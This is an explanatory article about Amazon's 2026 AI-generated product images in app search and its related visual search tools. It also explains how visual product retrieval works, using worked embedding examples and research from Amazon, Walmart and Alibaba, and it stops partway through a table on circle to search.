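# Amazon's AI-generated images in shopping search

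## What Amazon announced in June 2026

On 3 June 2026, Amazon began showing AI-generated pictures of products to people searching in its shopping app in the United States. The pictures appear below the search bar while a shopper is still typing. They show what the typed words describe, such as a shirt, a sofa or a rug, but the pictured item may not exist. Tapping a picture leads to real products that look like it. The marketing news site PPC Land (2026) reported that Mihir Bhanot, Amazon's director of search, announced the feature in a company blog post, together with seven other tools for finding products by their looks. Technology writers objected the same day, arguing that people open a shopping app to buy real products.

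The feature is meant for shoppers who can picture an item but cannot name it. Amazon says it sells hundreds of millions of products. Each has a listing with text and at least one catalogue photo, a photograph of the real product. Shoppers who type the term sellers use will usually find an item quickly, but those who describe it in other words may miss it. This difference between a shopper's description and the shop's term is the vocabulary gap. In the June post, Amazon gave two examples: a customer who wants a shirt with a draped collar but cannot think of the term "cowl neck", and another who wants a couch with woven side panels but does not know the word "rattan".

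Amazon had faced this problem before. In September 2023 it wrote that one of its most complex cases was a customer who needs a replacement part for a home appliance but doesn't know what the part is called. Its solution then was visual search, which finds products by comparing pictures instead of words. The customer photographs the part, and Amazon looks for products that resemble it. This only helps someone who has the object at hand or has found a picture of it. The 2026 feature creates a picture for shoppers who have only an idea of what they want, such as a shirt.

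### One search, step by step

When a shopper starts to type a description of a shirt with a draped collar into the search bar of Amazon's phone app, pictures of such shirts now appear under the bar, where the app has long shown suggested searches. The pictures come from a text-to-image model, an AI model that produces pictures from written descriptions. Such a model has learned from a very large number of captioned pictures which shapes, colours and textures go with which words. Each picture it makes from the shopper's words is called a generated image, and it may show a product that doesn't exist.

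The pictures change as the shopper adds words. An Amazon representative gave the example of a rug, according to Android Central's *I'm not sure Amazon's AI-gen images in search is the best approach* (2026). A search for a rug may bring up basic results, but the shopper can add that it should be round and "blue and cream". The representative described the images as "visual representations of the keywords customers are typing". This description is more modest than the June post, where Amazon wrote of bringing the customer's vision to life, and it is more accurate, at least for a model that has only the typed words to go on. If the shopper searches for a shirt without mentioning sleeves, the model still supplies that detail by showing sleeves of some length or none at all.

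The pictures carry an "AI image" label, and text on the screen invites the shopper to "find products that look like these AI images", as 9to5Google's *Amazon now generates images of fake products* showed on the day of the launch. She taps the picture closest to what she had in mind, and the app shows her real products that resemble it. From there she shops as she would after any other search. She may also learn the missing term if the sellers of those shirts have put "cowl neck" in the product titles.

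Some early coverage confused the order of these steps. For example, Thurrott's *Amazon Search Will Now Generate AI Images of Products* placed the invented products in the search results. According to Amazon, they appear one step earlier, among the suggestions, and shoppers can't add them to a cart.

### Where the feature works

At launch, the generated images covered the apparel and home categories. Amazon wrote that the feature works best "where visual details matter most", and people choose a dress or a lamp largely by its looks. The feature is available only to customers in the United States, through the Amazon Shopping app on iOS and Android.

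9to5Google reported that the feature was available from 3 June. Amazon was a little more cautious, writing in a footnote that the feature was "rolling out" to US customers, with more categories to come "over time". Companies commonly say "rolling out" when they switch a feature on for some users before others, so a US customer with the right app may not have seen any generated images that week. Amazon gave no date for reaching everyone and did not name the next category. Five days later, the trade publication Retail Dive still described the same two categories.

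As of early December 2026, Amazon does not appear to have announced a new category or a second country for the generated images, or to have withdrawn them. Amazon's online index of its AI news had no item on the subject in early October. The feature is also missing from a list of 11 AI shopping tools for the holiday season that Amazon updated on 9 November. That omission may mean little, because the list also leaves out "Shop by style", the other new feature from June, and does not mention Lens Live by name, though Amazon had promoted that tool heavily. Most of the list concerns deals, price alerts and the company's shopping assistant.

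### The eight features and their dates

Amazon introduced its June post as a roundup of visual search "features and enhancements", and most of what it rounded up was already in the app. Only the first two items carry the footnote about rolling out. The other six had been available for anything from nine months to almost three years. Several of them belong to Amazon Lens, the company's tool for searching with a photo, an uploaded image or a barcode. In the order of the post, with the date by which each was available, the eight are:

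1. Generated images in the search bar: the app pictures what the shopper is describing and leads from the picture to similar products. June 2026.
2. "Shop by style": a search for clothing or accessories, such as "women's silk shirt", brings up AI-generated collages with themes like "Urban luxe" or "Soft elegance", and each collage opens a page of items to buy. June 2026.
3. Lens Live: the app matches products continuously while the camera is open and shows them in a row at the bottom of the screen. September 2025.
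4. Visual Suggestions: when someone types a broad term such as "flannel shirt", the app offers pictures that narrow the search to one kind. October 2024.
5. Text with an image search: a shopper uploads a picture of a beige sofa and adds "like this, but in white". September 2023.
6. The Amazon Lens widget: a button on the iPhone's lock screen opens the camera search directly. March 2025.
7. "More like this": a tap on a product in the search results brings up others that look similar, for a shopper who likes a dress but wants it longer or with sleeves. October 2024.
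8. Circle to search: the shopper draws a circle around one item in an uploaded image, and Amazon Lens searches for that item alone. October 2024.

Four of the dates can be checked against Amazon's *5 new visual search features* (2024), published on 2 October 2024. *5 new visual search features* lists Visual Suggestions, adding text to an image, "More like this", circle to search, and product videos in the search results. Amazon announced all of these except the videos again in June 2026, with the same flannel shirt, beige three-seat sofa and dress as examples, and described circle to search in almost the same words. The tools date from October 2024 at the latest, because Amazon wrote at the time that it had introduced them "in recent months".

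One of the four, the option of adding text to an image search, is older still. Retail Dive dated it to 2024, but PetaPixel's *Amazon Now Lets You Search for Products Seen in Photos* (2023) reported it in September 2023. Amazon's own post from that month describes a "+ Add text" prompt beside the shopper's photo and gives the example of a customer who photographs a dishwasher part and types the machine's brand. The 2024 announcement referred to "any image" that customers upload, so Amazon may have widened the option in between.

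The lock-screen widget appears in a guide to Amazon Lens that Amazon published before the June post. The guide also reports that the number of Lens customers had grown by more than 50% in a year. ETCentric's *Amazon's Lens Live Brings Real-Time AI Shopping to Mobile* attributes that figure to a "March explainer", which places the guide in March 2025. Chain Store Age's *Amazon continues Google competition with launch of new visual search features* also lists the widget among recent Amazon launches.

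Lens Live started on 2 September 2025 for tens of millions of customers, at first only on iOS, according to PPC Land's report from the time. Amazon has since updated its page on the tool to include Android. The June post mentions captions that describe the scene when the camera cannot identify an item. These may be newer, since Amazon's earlier page doesn't mention them. The post also says that Lens Live now includes Alexa for Shopping, Amazon's AI shopping assistant. Lens Live already had an assistant, Rufus, at launch, and Alexa for Shopping replaced Rufus for US customers on 13 May 2026, according to Axios' *Amazon pushes Alexa+ deeper into AI-powered shopping* (2026).

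Several reports in June treated all the features on Amazon's list as new. PPC Land described "More like this" as a new shortcut and the widget as new for iOS, although it had itself listed "More like this" and circle to search among Amazon's new features in October 2024. 9to5Google included both among the updates that Amazon was rolling out. India TV (2026) reported that the features, including the widget and circle to search, were now reaching US customers. Android Authority's *Amazon's new AI search shows imaginary items first* (2026) more accurately called some of the Lens tools recent improvements, and was later corrected on the availability of Lens Live. Amazon's wording made this mistake easy, because Amazon wrote in its post "Now, you can instantly launch" the camera from the lock screen, and nearly the same sentence appears in its guide from the year before.

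Of Amazon's earlier features, Visual Suggestions is the most similar to the generated images. Since 2024 it has shown shoppers pictures as they type, and it too lets them choose by appearance. But its pictures represent kinds of product that Amazon has already categorized, such as different types of flannel shirt. The new feature bases its pictures on the shopper's own description, whether or not Amazon sells anything that matches. PPC Land made a similar distinction, saying that the earlier tools found real products or narrowed them down, while the new one starts with something that has never existed.

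### What Amazon has not disclosed

In its June post, Amazon does not name the text-to-image model or say whether it built the model itself. It has given more detail about other tools. For Lens Live, it named the cloud services involved and described both the software on the phone that spots objects and the model that compares the camera's view with billions of products. Amazon says that tapping a generated image leads to "visually similar products", which suggests that the system compares pictures. It has not said whether the system still takes the typed words into account. If it does, a shopper who typed "linen" is less likely to get results that only look like linen.

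It is also unclear whether the app makes each picture afresh. Amazon writes that the feature generates images "in real time" and that they "instantly take shape", which most naturally means that the model runs while the customer types. But the shopper would see much the same thing if Amazon had made pictures for common descriptions in advance and the app fetched the nearest one, or if it stored each new picture for the next person who typed the same words. Stored pictures could be checked before anyone saw them, for instance to remove garments that nobody sells or could sew. Making a fresh picture for every added word would take far more computing than using stored ones, so outsiders can only guess at what the feature costs to run without knowing which method Amazon uses.

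"Shop by style" is similarly unclear. Amazon calls the collages AI-generated but has not said whether a model draws the clothes or only selects and arranges catalogue photos of them. The second seems more likely, since customers can shop the items from the page behind each collage.

The largest gap in what Amazon has disclosed is the lack of figures on how many people have seen the generated images, how often they tap them, or whether they buy more or return less afterwards. That was to be expected on launch day, but it is more noticeable six months later because Amazon often gives numbers for similar tools. In October 2024 it reported that visual searches worldwide had risen 70% in a year. In November 2025 it said that photo searches in Amazon Lens had more than doubled since 2023, that Lens Live had raised engagement with Lens by 13%, and that customers who used Rufus while shopping were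 over 60% more likely to buy.

Those figures come from Amazon, which did not say what it counts as engagement. People who consult a shopping assistant may well have already been closer to buying, so the figure for Rufus does not show that the assistant caused the purchases. There is no comparable figure for the generated images.

In the same November 2025 post, Amazon said that it often releases shopping tools in beta to learn what customers like, and that it will "evolve and move on quickly" if something else solves the problem better. The generated images could still be in such a trial, with a limited number of customers and no result that Amazon considers ready to publish, so the company's silence does not mean that the feature has failed.

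## How a picture is matched to products on sale

When a shopper taps a generated image, the image becomes a search query. Amazon has not confirmed which of its systems matches the image with products, but researchers at Amazon, Walmart and Alibaba have described their companies' visual search systems. In most of them, a model turns each picture into a list of numbers, and the system looks for the products whose pictures have the closest numbers to the shopper's picture.

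The same basic method also works with AI-generated pictures. The shopping app Glance AI uses it to match AI-generated outfits against more than 12 million real products, as Pradeep M, Pallod and colleagues reported in *LookSync* (2025).

### Turning pictures into numbers

The list of numbers is called an embedding. It is produced by an encoder, a neural network that turns a picture or some text into a fixed number of values. Training adjusts the encoder until similar products get similar values. Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers. Walmart's live system uses 256 per product, according to *Graded-Relevance Composed Multimodal Retrieval for E-commerce Visual Search at Scale* (Gupta, Mohapatra and colleagues, 2026).

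Three numbers are enough to show how the comparison works. Suppose a shopper uploads a picture of a beige three-seat sofa, and the encoder turns it into (0.8, 0.6, 0). The shop sells three products:

- Product A, a beige sofa with a somewhat different shape: (0.6, 0.8, 0)
- Product B, a white floor lamp: (0, 0.6, 0.8)
- Product C, the same sofa as in the picture, but in white: (0.64, 0.48, 0.6)

In this invented example, the third number stands for whiteness. The numbers in a real embedding rarely have a meaning that anyone could name.

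Each list can also serve as coordinates, so that every product becomes an arrow pointing somewhere in space. Cosine similarity measures how closely two arrows agree in direction. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. To calculate it, multiply the two lists number by number, add up the results, and divide by the lengths of both arrows. All the arrows here have length 1 (for the query, 0.8² + 0.6² = 1), so the division changes nothing:

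- Query and A: 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 + 0 × 0 = 0.96
- Query and B: 0.8 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.36
- Query and C: 0.8 × 0.64 + 0.6 × 0.48 + 0 × 0.6 = 0.80

The shop would therefore show A first, then C, then B. This order suits a shopper who wants a beige sofa, but not one who wants this particular shape in any colour. Cosine similarity does not distinguish between these two shoppers. What counts as similar depends entirely on what the numbers came to represent during the encoder's training.

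### Searching a very large catalogue

The shop can calculate its products' embeddings in advance, so it only needs to encode the shopper's picture during the search. Comparing that picture with every product would still take too long. With a billion products and 256 numbers for each, a single search would need 256 billion multiplications. Shops therefore use approximate nearest-neighbour search, which finds most of the closest products while checking only a small part of the catalogue.

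One widely used method comes from Malkov and Yashunin (2016), in *Efficient and robust approximate nearest neighbor search using Hierarchical Navigable Small World*. It links each product to others with similar embeddings and arranges the products in layers. The bottom layer contains everything. Each layer above it contains a random selection from the layer below, so the links there cover longer distances. If one product in ten moves up each time, a billion products need about nine layers above the bottom one. A search then runs as follows:

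1. It starts from a fixed product in the top layer and compares the query with the products linked to it.
2. It moves to whichever of these is closest to the query, and repeats this until no linked product is closer.
3. It drops to the next layer, starts again from the product it has reached, and follows the shorter links there.
4. In the bottom layer it keeps a list of the best products found so far, perhaps a hundred, and follows their links until these lead to nothing better.

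A search for the beige sofa might go from a garden hose to a bookcase in the top layer, then to an armchair, and only in the lower layers from one sofa to another. The number of steps grows with the logarithm of the catalogue's size. A catalogue ten times as large needs roughly one more layer, whereas comparing the picture with every product would take ten times the work.

The search sometimes misses a close product because no link led to it. Malkov and Yashunin measure this by recall, here the share of the true nearest neighbours that the search finds. A longer list in the last step improves recall but takes more time. Perfect recall means only that the search found the same products as a full comparison would, so if the encoder has placed a lamp next to a sofa, a search for the sofa will still return the lamp.

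Many systems then sort the results again with a slower model. *Pailitao-VL* (Chen, Ju and colleagues, 2026) describes this arrangement at Alibaba, the Chinese company that runs the shopping platform Taobao and its visual search service, Pailitao. The embedding search narrows about a billion products to about a hundred. A second model, the reranker, then processes the query and these candidates together and puts the candidates in order. This can recover details that were lost when the encoder reduced the whole picture to one list of numbers. The embedding model takes 67 milliseconds per query and the reranker 76, which is fast enough for a waiting shopper.

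### The system Amazon described in 2024

In August 2024, Amazon researchers published an account of the models the company then used for visual search. Amazon may have replaced these models since, and it has not said whether it ever runs generated images through them. The account still shows what problems a shop of Amazon's size had to solve before customers could search with a picture.

*Bringing Multimodality to Amazon Visual Search System* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes a fault in systems that learn from pictures alone. These systems train on pairs of photos, one showing a product in everyday surroundings and the other showing it on a plain background. They learn to match visual patterns, including ones that have little to do with what the product is, so a photo of zebra-print trousers could bring up a zebra-print mouse pad. Sometimes the background of the shopper's photo affected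 the results more than the product did. These errors got worse when the shop did not stock the exact item, and a generated image may well show an item that no shop stocks.

To address this, the team added text. A product title usually includes a word such as "trousers" or "mouse pad", so an encoder that has to match pictures with titles as well as with other pictures can't rely on stripes alone. The first version had three encoders: one for the shopper's photo, one for the catalogue photo and one for the product text. The two image encoders used the same internal settings.

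A later version added a fourth encoder for short searches typed by customers. The team hoped training on these searches would help bridge the vocabulary gap, which Amazon now wants to close with generated images.

To train the encoders, the team used a contrastive loss, a penalty that shrinks as a photo moves closer to its own product than to others. The training program takes a batch of photos along with the right product for each. It calculates how similar a photo is to every product in the batch and converts the similarities into shares that add up to 1:

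share of a product = exp(its similarity / τ) ÷ the sum of exp(similarity / τ) over all products in the batch

Here exp(x) is the number e raised to the power x, and τ, the temperature, controls how strongly small differences count. The loss is the negative logarithm of the right product's share. With the three products above as a tiny batch and τ at 0.1, product A gets a share of 83%, C gets 17% and B gets 0.2%. If A is the right answer, the loss is 0.19. If C is right, the loss is 1.79, and the program adjusts the encoders to bring the photo and C closer together and move A away from the photo.

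Amazon's batches contained 32,768 examples, so training compared each photo with tens of thousands of wrong matches. The three-encoder model applied the loss to three pairings: photo with catalogue photo, photo with product text, and catalogue photo with product text. Adding typed searches raised the number of pairings to six.

The three-encoder model was trained on 100 million everyday images of 23 million products, covering 17 countries. Only some of these products came with typed searches. The four-encoder model was trained on 400 million examples, made by combining 57 million images of 13 million products with up to nine searches per product.

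For the main test, the researchers took 46,096 everyday photos of 8,090 products and searched an index of about one million products. They reported Recall@k, the share of searches in which the right product was among the first k results. Their results cover many combinations of model, training data and task, and most of them differ in several ways at once. The comparisons below use the same size of image encoder throughout, and each changes one thing:

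| What changed | Recall@1 | Recall@5 | Recall@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on pictures alone → on pictures and text | 0.18 → 0.19 | 0.27 → 0.30 | 0.31 → 0.35 |
| No earlier training on Amazon's catalogue → earlier training on its images and text | 0.19 → 0.30 | 0.30 → 0.45 | 0.35 → 0.51 |
| Index of catalogue photos → index of photos and titles | 0.30 → 0.37 | 0.45 → 0.51 | 0.51 → 0.55 |
| Three encoders → four, searching with a photo | 0.34 → 0.38 | 0.52 → 0.54 | 0.58 → 0.58 |
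| Three encoders → four, searching with a photo and text | 0.37 → 0.57 | 0.55 → 0.74 | 0.61 → 0.79 |

Adding text to the training loss helped a little, but earlier training on the catalogue helped far more. That training also paired images with text, which fits the team's argument, but it brought in a great deal of extra data too. For searches with only a photo, the fourth encoder added little, and a bigger model helped more. The best version combined a much larger image encoder with both kinds of training and reached a Recall@10 of 0.79 on these searches.

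These figures are limited evidence of how well the system matches generated images. The test counted a result as right only if it was the exact product in the photo, so an almost identical sofa scored no better than an unrelated product. A generated image has no single right answer of this kind. The test index was also less than 1% of the size of the live one. This makes an exact match harder to find because many of the closest products are missing, but it also leaves fewer lookalikes that could be returned instead.

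Amazon also ran A/B tests, which give two versions of a service to randomly chosen groups of users and compare the results. The tests measured click-through rate, the share of displayed results that people click. The three-encoder model raised the click-through rate of image searches by 4.95%, and the four-encoder model raised it by a further 1.13%, for a combined gain of about 6.1%. These figures are relative, so a rate of 10% would have become about 10.5% with the first model. Zhu and colleagues do not give the underlying rates or the length of the tests. Clicks are an indirect sign of a good match, since a shopper may click on an odd result out of curiosity, though there is no obvious reason the new models would produce more odd results.

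The researchers named two remaining weaknesses. In some cases the model ranked a rough match above an exact one, which would matter less for a picture of something that doesn't exist. It also did poorly when a search depended on exact text such as a size or part number, which would affect a customer looking for a dishwasher part.

Chen and colleagues at Alibaba object to contrastive training itself. They argue that most of the wrong answers in a random batch are too easy, so the encoder learns to tell a saloon car from an SUV but not this year's model from last year's. Picking harder wrong answers is risky because some of them turn out to be the right product seen from another angle. Their encoder instead learns to assign each picture to one of a very large set of fixed product identities. In Alibaba's A/B tests, it raised the total value of goods sold across the platform by 2%. The encoder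 also had carefully cleaned training data, so this result supports the encoder as a whole more than it supports the argument against contrastive training.

### Adding text: "like this, but in white"

A shopper who uploads the beige sofa can add the words "like this, but in white". Once an encoder has placed pictures and text in the same space, there is a simple way to combine them. Zhu and colleagues take a weighted sum:

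combined query = w × image embedding + (1 − w) × text embedding

The weight w sets how much the picture counts. Suppose the text encoder turns "white" into (0, 0, 1), and w is 0.7. The combined query is then 0.7 × (0.8, 0.6, 0) + 0.3 × (0, 0, 1) = (0.56, 0.42, 0.3). This arrow is shorter than 1, about 0.76, so the division by length now matters:

- Product A: (0.56 × 0.6 + 0.42 × 0.8) ÷ 0.76 ≈ 0.88
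- Product B: (0.42 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.8) ÷ 0.76 ≈ 0.65
- Product C: (0.56 × 0.64 + 0.42 × 0.48 + 0.3 × 0.6) ÷ 0.76 ≈ 0.97

The white sofa now ranks above the beige one. The rest of the search works as before because the combined query is still a single list of numbers.

In this example, C comes first only if the weight w is between about 0.31 and 0.79. If w is higher, the beige sofa comes first, as it would if the shopper had typed nothing. If w is lower, the white lamp comes first, because being white counts for more than being a sofa. Zhu and colleagues used different weights for the query and for the products, and chose them by trying many combinations and keeping the best.

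The fourth encoder made the model better at using text added to a photo. Adding text raised Recall@10 from 0.58 to 0.79 with four encoders, but only from 0.58 to 0.61 with three. Both models trained on the same examples, but only the four-encoder model also learned from customers' short searches.

Real shoppers probably gain less than this. The researchers wrote the test searches from the attributes of the right product, so the text was always accurate, and they chose the weights using the same test whose results they reported. In the live A/B test, the four-encoder model raised the click-through rate of searches that combined a picture and text by 1.35%.

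Amazon researchers had tried a similar sum five years earlier. In *Joint Visual-Textual Embedding for Multimodal Style Search*, Sadeh, Fritz and colleagues (2019) took a picture's embedding, added the embeddings of words for what the shopper wanted and subtracted those of words for what she did not want. For the sofa, this would mean the picture minus "beige" plus "white". They tested the method with 1,500 requests on a catalogue of 1.5 million items of clothing. They scored the results from 0 to 1 on how much they looked like the original and, separately, on how well they met the request.

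For colour changes, the sum scored 0.80 for similarity to the original but only 0.41 for matching the request. When the team also favoured products whose photos seemed to have the right attributes, the request score rose to 0.59 and the similarity score fell to 0.62. Some of that drop is unavoidable, since a sofa in another colour looks less like the original.

Gupta and colleagues at Walmart think a sum is unsuitable for such requests because it adds "white", when the shopper wants white to replace beige and everything else to stay the same. Their system uses a single model that takes in the picture and the text together, so the words can affect how it encodes the picture.

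Walmart's test results only partly support this. Walmart gave SigLIP2, a model that encodes pictures and text separately and then combines them, the same training as its own model. SigLIP2 scored 0.10 to 0.12 lower at placing exact or near matches among the first five results. But the gap was about as wide for searches that asked for no change, so Walmart's model may be better in general.

### Walmart's four grades of match

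Amazon's training and testing both treated each product as either right or wrong. Gupta and colleagues argue that this doesn't suit shopping, where products can match a search to different degrees. For a shopper looking for a grey velvet three-seat sofa, they write, an identical sofa is an exact match, the same sofa in beige is a near match, an ordinary grey three-seater is a partial match, and a velvet armchair is irrelevant. A good search should show them in that order.

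To see how common each grade is, the researchers built a test set from Walmart's catalogue and from photos in customer reviews. For each query they pooled the top results of several embedding models, about 200 products in all, and had Google's AI model Gemini 2.5 Pro grade them. The average numbers per query were:

| Type of search | Exact | Near | Partial | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home, similar item | 9.55 | 21.50 | 128.43 | 42.82 |
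| Home, item with a change | 4.57 | 25.31 | 120.29 | 52.17 |
| Fashion, similar item | 6.03 | 18.23 | 118.94 | 62.59 |
| Fashion, item with a change | 4.35 | 25.12 | 112.97 | 60.69 |

Partial matches outnumber exact and near matches together by about four to one or more. Training with only two labels must treat a sofa of the wrong colour and material either as fully right or as no better than an armchair, even though the shopper might well buy it. The numbers describe products that search models had already picked out, so they do not show how much of the whole catalogue matches a typical picture. The queries also came from photos of real products, which are more likely to have an exact match than a picture of an invented shirt.

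Gemini also produced the training data. It picked out objects in catalogue photos and wrote requests for changes, such as a different colour. An existing search model then found candidate products for each query, and Gemini graded every one. The researchers trained a first version of their own model, used it to find more candidates that it was likely to get wrong, had Gemini grade those, and trained again. Three rounds produced about 3.5 million graded query-product pairs, 1.4 million of which included a requested change.

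The loss compares angles. Whenever one product has a better grade than another, its arrow should be at a smaller angle to its query. For each pair of examples with different grades, the training program calculates

exp((angle of the better match − angle of the worse match) / τ)

and the loss is the logarithm of 1 plus the sum of these terms. A pair in the right order adds almost nothing, while a pair in the wrong order can add a lot. In the sofa example, C is the same sofa in another colour and so a near match by Walmart's description, while A is a partial match. But A is at an angle of 16 degrees to the query and C at 37. Training would push to reverse them. With four grades there are six such orderings to enforce, from exact above near to partial above irrelevant. With two labels there is only one.

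To measure the effect of the grades alone, the team trained the same model on the same 3.5 million pairs with two, three and four grades. They measured ranking quality with NDCG@10, which gives more credit for results with better grades and for placing them higher among the first ten, with 1 for a perfect order. With four grades instead of two, the score was 4.9% higher for similar-item searches, rising from 0.870 to 0.913, and 5.9% higher for searches with a change. Merging near and partial matches into one grade lost most of the gain, so the distinction between the two seems to be what matters.

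However, the test favours the four-grade model. It scores results using the same four grades the model was trained on, and Gemini assigned those grades in both training and testing. If Gemini grades the similarity of dresses in odd ways, a model that has learned to reproduce its grades will still score well.

The grades are not entirely consistent either. In the paper's introduction, the same sofa in beige instead of grey is a near match, but in its instructions to Gemini, a product that differs only in being green instead of red is a partial match. On FashionIQ, a public test that accepts only one right answer and does not depend on Gemini's grades, Walmart's model scored slightly higher than the best earlier system in the comparison, 0.670 against 0.664.

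Walmart has deployed the system for part of its traffic. Gupta and colleagues do not report how it affected clicks or sales.

### Alibaba's direct route to a product list

The systems described so far all turn a query into an embedding and then look for its neighbours. Alibaba has deployed a different kind of system. The *PailitaoMMSearch2.0 Technical Report* (Ye, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that takes a picture and a typed request and outputs the codes of the products to show, without a separate search through embeddings.

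The codes have to carry meaning, because a model could hardly predict a random stock number from a photo. Rajput, Mehta and colleagues developed such codes, called semantic IDs, for product recommendations in *Recommender Systems with Generative Retrieval* (2023). They start with an ordinary embedding and describe it in steps, each using a codebook, which is a numbered list of standard embeddings.

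Product C, the white sofa, has the embedding (0.64, 0.48, 0.6). Suppose the closest entry in the first codebook is number 7, which stands for (0.6, 0.5, 0.5). Subtracting it leaves (0.04, −0.02, 0.1). In the second codebook, the closest entry to this remainder is number 1, which stands for (0, 0, 0.1). Subtracting that leaves (0.04, −0.02, 0). In the third codebook, the closest entry to the new remainder is number 4, which stands for (0.04, 0, 0). The sofa's code is therefore 7, 1, 4. The first number roughly describes the embedding and the later ones refine the description, so products with similar embeddings tend to have codes that begin the same way.

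Alibaba's codebooks have 8,192 entries each, which allows about 550 billion different codes, but products can still share one. *Pailitao-MMSearch* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the July 2026 version, each code that was the right answer to a search covered about 24 products on average. That version therefore produced an embedding along with the code and used the embedding to choose among those products. In PailitaoMMSearch2.0, each valid code leads to one product, though it is unclear how the system separates products that are almost the same.

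The model writes a code one number at a time, much as a chatbot writes one word after another. It gives every possible first number a probability and keeps the most likely ones. It then works out likely second numbers for each of these, keeps the most likely pairs, and does the same for the third number. This procedure, called beam search, produces several complete codes, which make up the product list. The model can also write a short piece of reasoning before the codes.

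Because one model handles the picture and the words together, it can respond to requests for more than similar products. A shopper can upload a picture of a shirt and ask for sports shorts to match it, whereas a system based on visual likeness would tend to return more shirts. The team trained the model on about 60 million examples built from known relations between products and 10 million from real searches, covering similar items, changed items and matching items. It then improved the model by reinforcement learning, in which an AI judge scored the products the model proposed and training made high-scoring answers more likely.

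In offline tests, an AI judge calibrated against human ratings scored the first ten results for each search. The new system did better overall than Alibaba's earlier one, with 55.1% of results rated excellent against 49.5%, and it took 278 milliseconds instead of 780. Its whole advantage in quality came from matching items, where it scored 74.3% against 44.2%. It scored lower than the earlier system on similar items (50.5% against 54.1%) and changed items (40.6% against 50.1%). So the earlier system, which combined embeddings, text search and reranking, still gave better results for a request like "the same sofa in white". That kind of request is also the closest to what a shopper wants after tapping a generated image that is nearly right.

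Alibaba tested the new system on about 10% of traffic for around 14 days. In the part of Pailitao where people search with pictures and text, views of product pages rose by 17.90%, purchases by 27.04% and the total value of goods sold by 8.94%. Click-through rate rose by 0.58 percentage points, and the share of clicks that led to a purchase by 0.37 points. All these gains were statistically significant, and Alibaba has since moved all traffic in the tested services to the new system. Purchases grew much faster than their total value, which implies the average purchase was worth about 14% less than before. Some of the growth may have come from cheap accessories, but the published figures do not break purchases down by type.

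The sales figures are more persuasive than the offline scores because they come from real customers, but they compare two complete systems, so they cannot show how much of the gain came from producing codes directly rather than from better training data or handling new kinds of request. They also apply to only one part of the service. When Alibaba tested direct product codes in the July version, the value of goods sold rose by 3.67% in the section that used them, but by only 1.02% across all of Pailitao.

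## Searching with the camera: Lens Live and circling an item

Generated images are meant for shoppers who have only an idea of what they want. Shoppers who can see the item, such as a lamp in a friend's living room, can search with a phone camera instead. Amazon Lens originally required them to take or upload a picture. Lens Live shows matches for whatever comes into view as they move the camera around the room.

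### From the camera to a row of products

Amazon has described in outline what happens after the shopper opens the camera from the search bar:

1. A small object detection model on the phone finds the main objects in view. Such a model works out where things are in a picture, usually by putting a box around each one.
2. A second model turns what the camera sees into an embedding.
3. The system compares this embedding with those of billions of Amazon products and retrieves identical or very similar ones.
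4. The best matches appear in a row at the bottom of the screen, which the shopper can swipe through.

If the app picks the wrong object, she can tap the right one. She can also tap a plus sign to add a match to her cart or a heart to save it to a wish list, without leaving the camera.

The detection model can be small because detecting that there is a lamp in the picture is fairly easy. The embedding model helps with the harder task of distinguishing that lamp from thousands of others. Running detection on the phone also reduces network traffic. A phone camera typically captures about 30 pictures a second, so a ten-second sweep of a living room produces about 300. With detection on the phone, the app can wait for a new object to come into view and then send a single query. Amazon has not said how many queries the app sends.

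Detection is the only step that Amazon says runs on the phone. The comparison with products almost certainly runs on Amazon's servers. Even at one byte per number and 256 numbers per product, the embeddings of a billion products would fill 256 gigabytes, more than many phones can hold. Amazon also names two of its cloud services, OpenSearch for searching large collections of data and SageMaker for running AI models. The phone still has to contact Amazon for every new set of matches, so the contrast PPC Land (2025) drew between Lens Live and tools that constantly send data to remote servers applies only to detection.

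It is less clear where the embedding model runs. If it runs on the phone, the phone only has to send Amazon a list of numbers. If it runs on Amazon's servers, as the use of SageMaker suggests, the phone has to send at least part of the picture.

### What Amazon says about keeping images

Amazon does not say in its descriptions of Lens Live whether it stores what the camera captures. According to its general privacy terms in *Changes to the Privacy Notice* (2025), the company uses images and videos from its camera services to respond to requests, provide the service and improve its services. It may also automatically collect the file names, dates, times and locations of uploaded images, so a customer who uploads a photo of her living room could also be telling Amazon when and where she took it. The notice contains no time limit for keeping Lens images.

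Amazon was more specific about Firefly, an older tool for recognising things through a phone's camera and microphone. According to the *Firefly FAQ*, Amazon keeps Firefly's images and audio in the cloud, and customers can delete them on an account page. Amazon does not appear to have published a similar explanation for Lens. Until at least mid-2026, Google had a separate setting for saving images from visual searches. Google's *Manage your Visual Search History in your Web & App Activity* explains that while the setting is off, Google does not save these images in the user's account activity, though it can still use previously saved ones to improve its technology.

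### Questions and captions

Under the row of matches, Lens Live shows short product summaries and suggested questions from Alexa for Shopping, and shoppers can tap "Ask about this" to ask their own. Much of this was already there in 2025, when the assistant was still Rufus, but Amazon has changed its example question. In 2025 it was "Will this sofa fit through a 30-inch doorway?", which someone might ask before buying the sofa. In June 2026 it was "How do I remove this coffee stain from my rug?", which presumably comes from someone who already owns the rug, and a search for similar products would only show more rugs without answering it.

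When the camera can't identify an item, the app now captions what is visible in the scene. An embedding search always returns a product, because some product always has the closest numbers. If a shopper points her phone at part of an old loom, the closest product might be a picture frame. To avoid presenting the frame as a match, the app needs a rule for rejecting poor matches, such as a minimum similarity score. Amazon has not published its rule.

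A caption may give the shopper a search term she did not know. The generated images address the same vocabulary gap from the opposite direction, by turning her words into a picture. Amazon promises that the captions always provide "a useful starting point", but it has published no figures on their accuracy. Objects that are hard to match may also be hard to describe, and a caption like "wooden object on a table" would not help her much.

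### Circling one item in a picture

Circle to search lets shoppers pick out one product in an uploaded photo or screenshot that shows several. They can also resize the box around an item or move it to another object.

A photo of a furnished room shows why searching for one item alone changes the results. Suppose the room contains the beige sofa from the earlier example, with the embedding (0.8, 0.6, 0), and a white floor lamp identical to the shop's product B, (0, 0.6, 0.8). An encoder that takes in the whole room has to produce one list of numbers for both. Real encoders combine objects in more complicated ways, but suppose this one takes the average, (0.4, 0.6, 0.4). The cosine similarities are then:

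| Product | Whole photo | Sofa circled | Lamp circled |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, a beige sofa with a somewhat different shape | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.48 |
| B, the white floor lamp | 0.82 | 0.36 | 1.00 |
| C, the same sofa as in the photo, but in white | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.77 |

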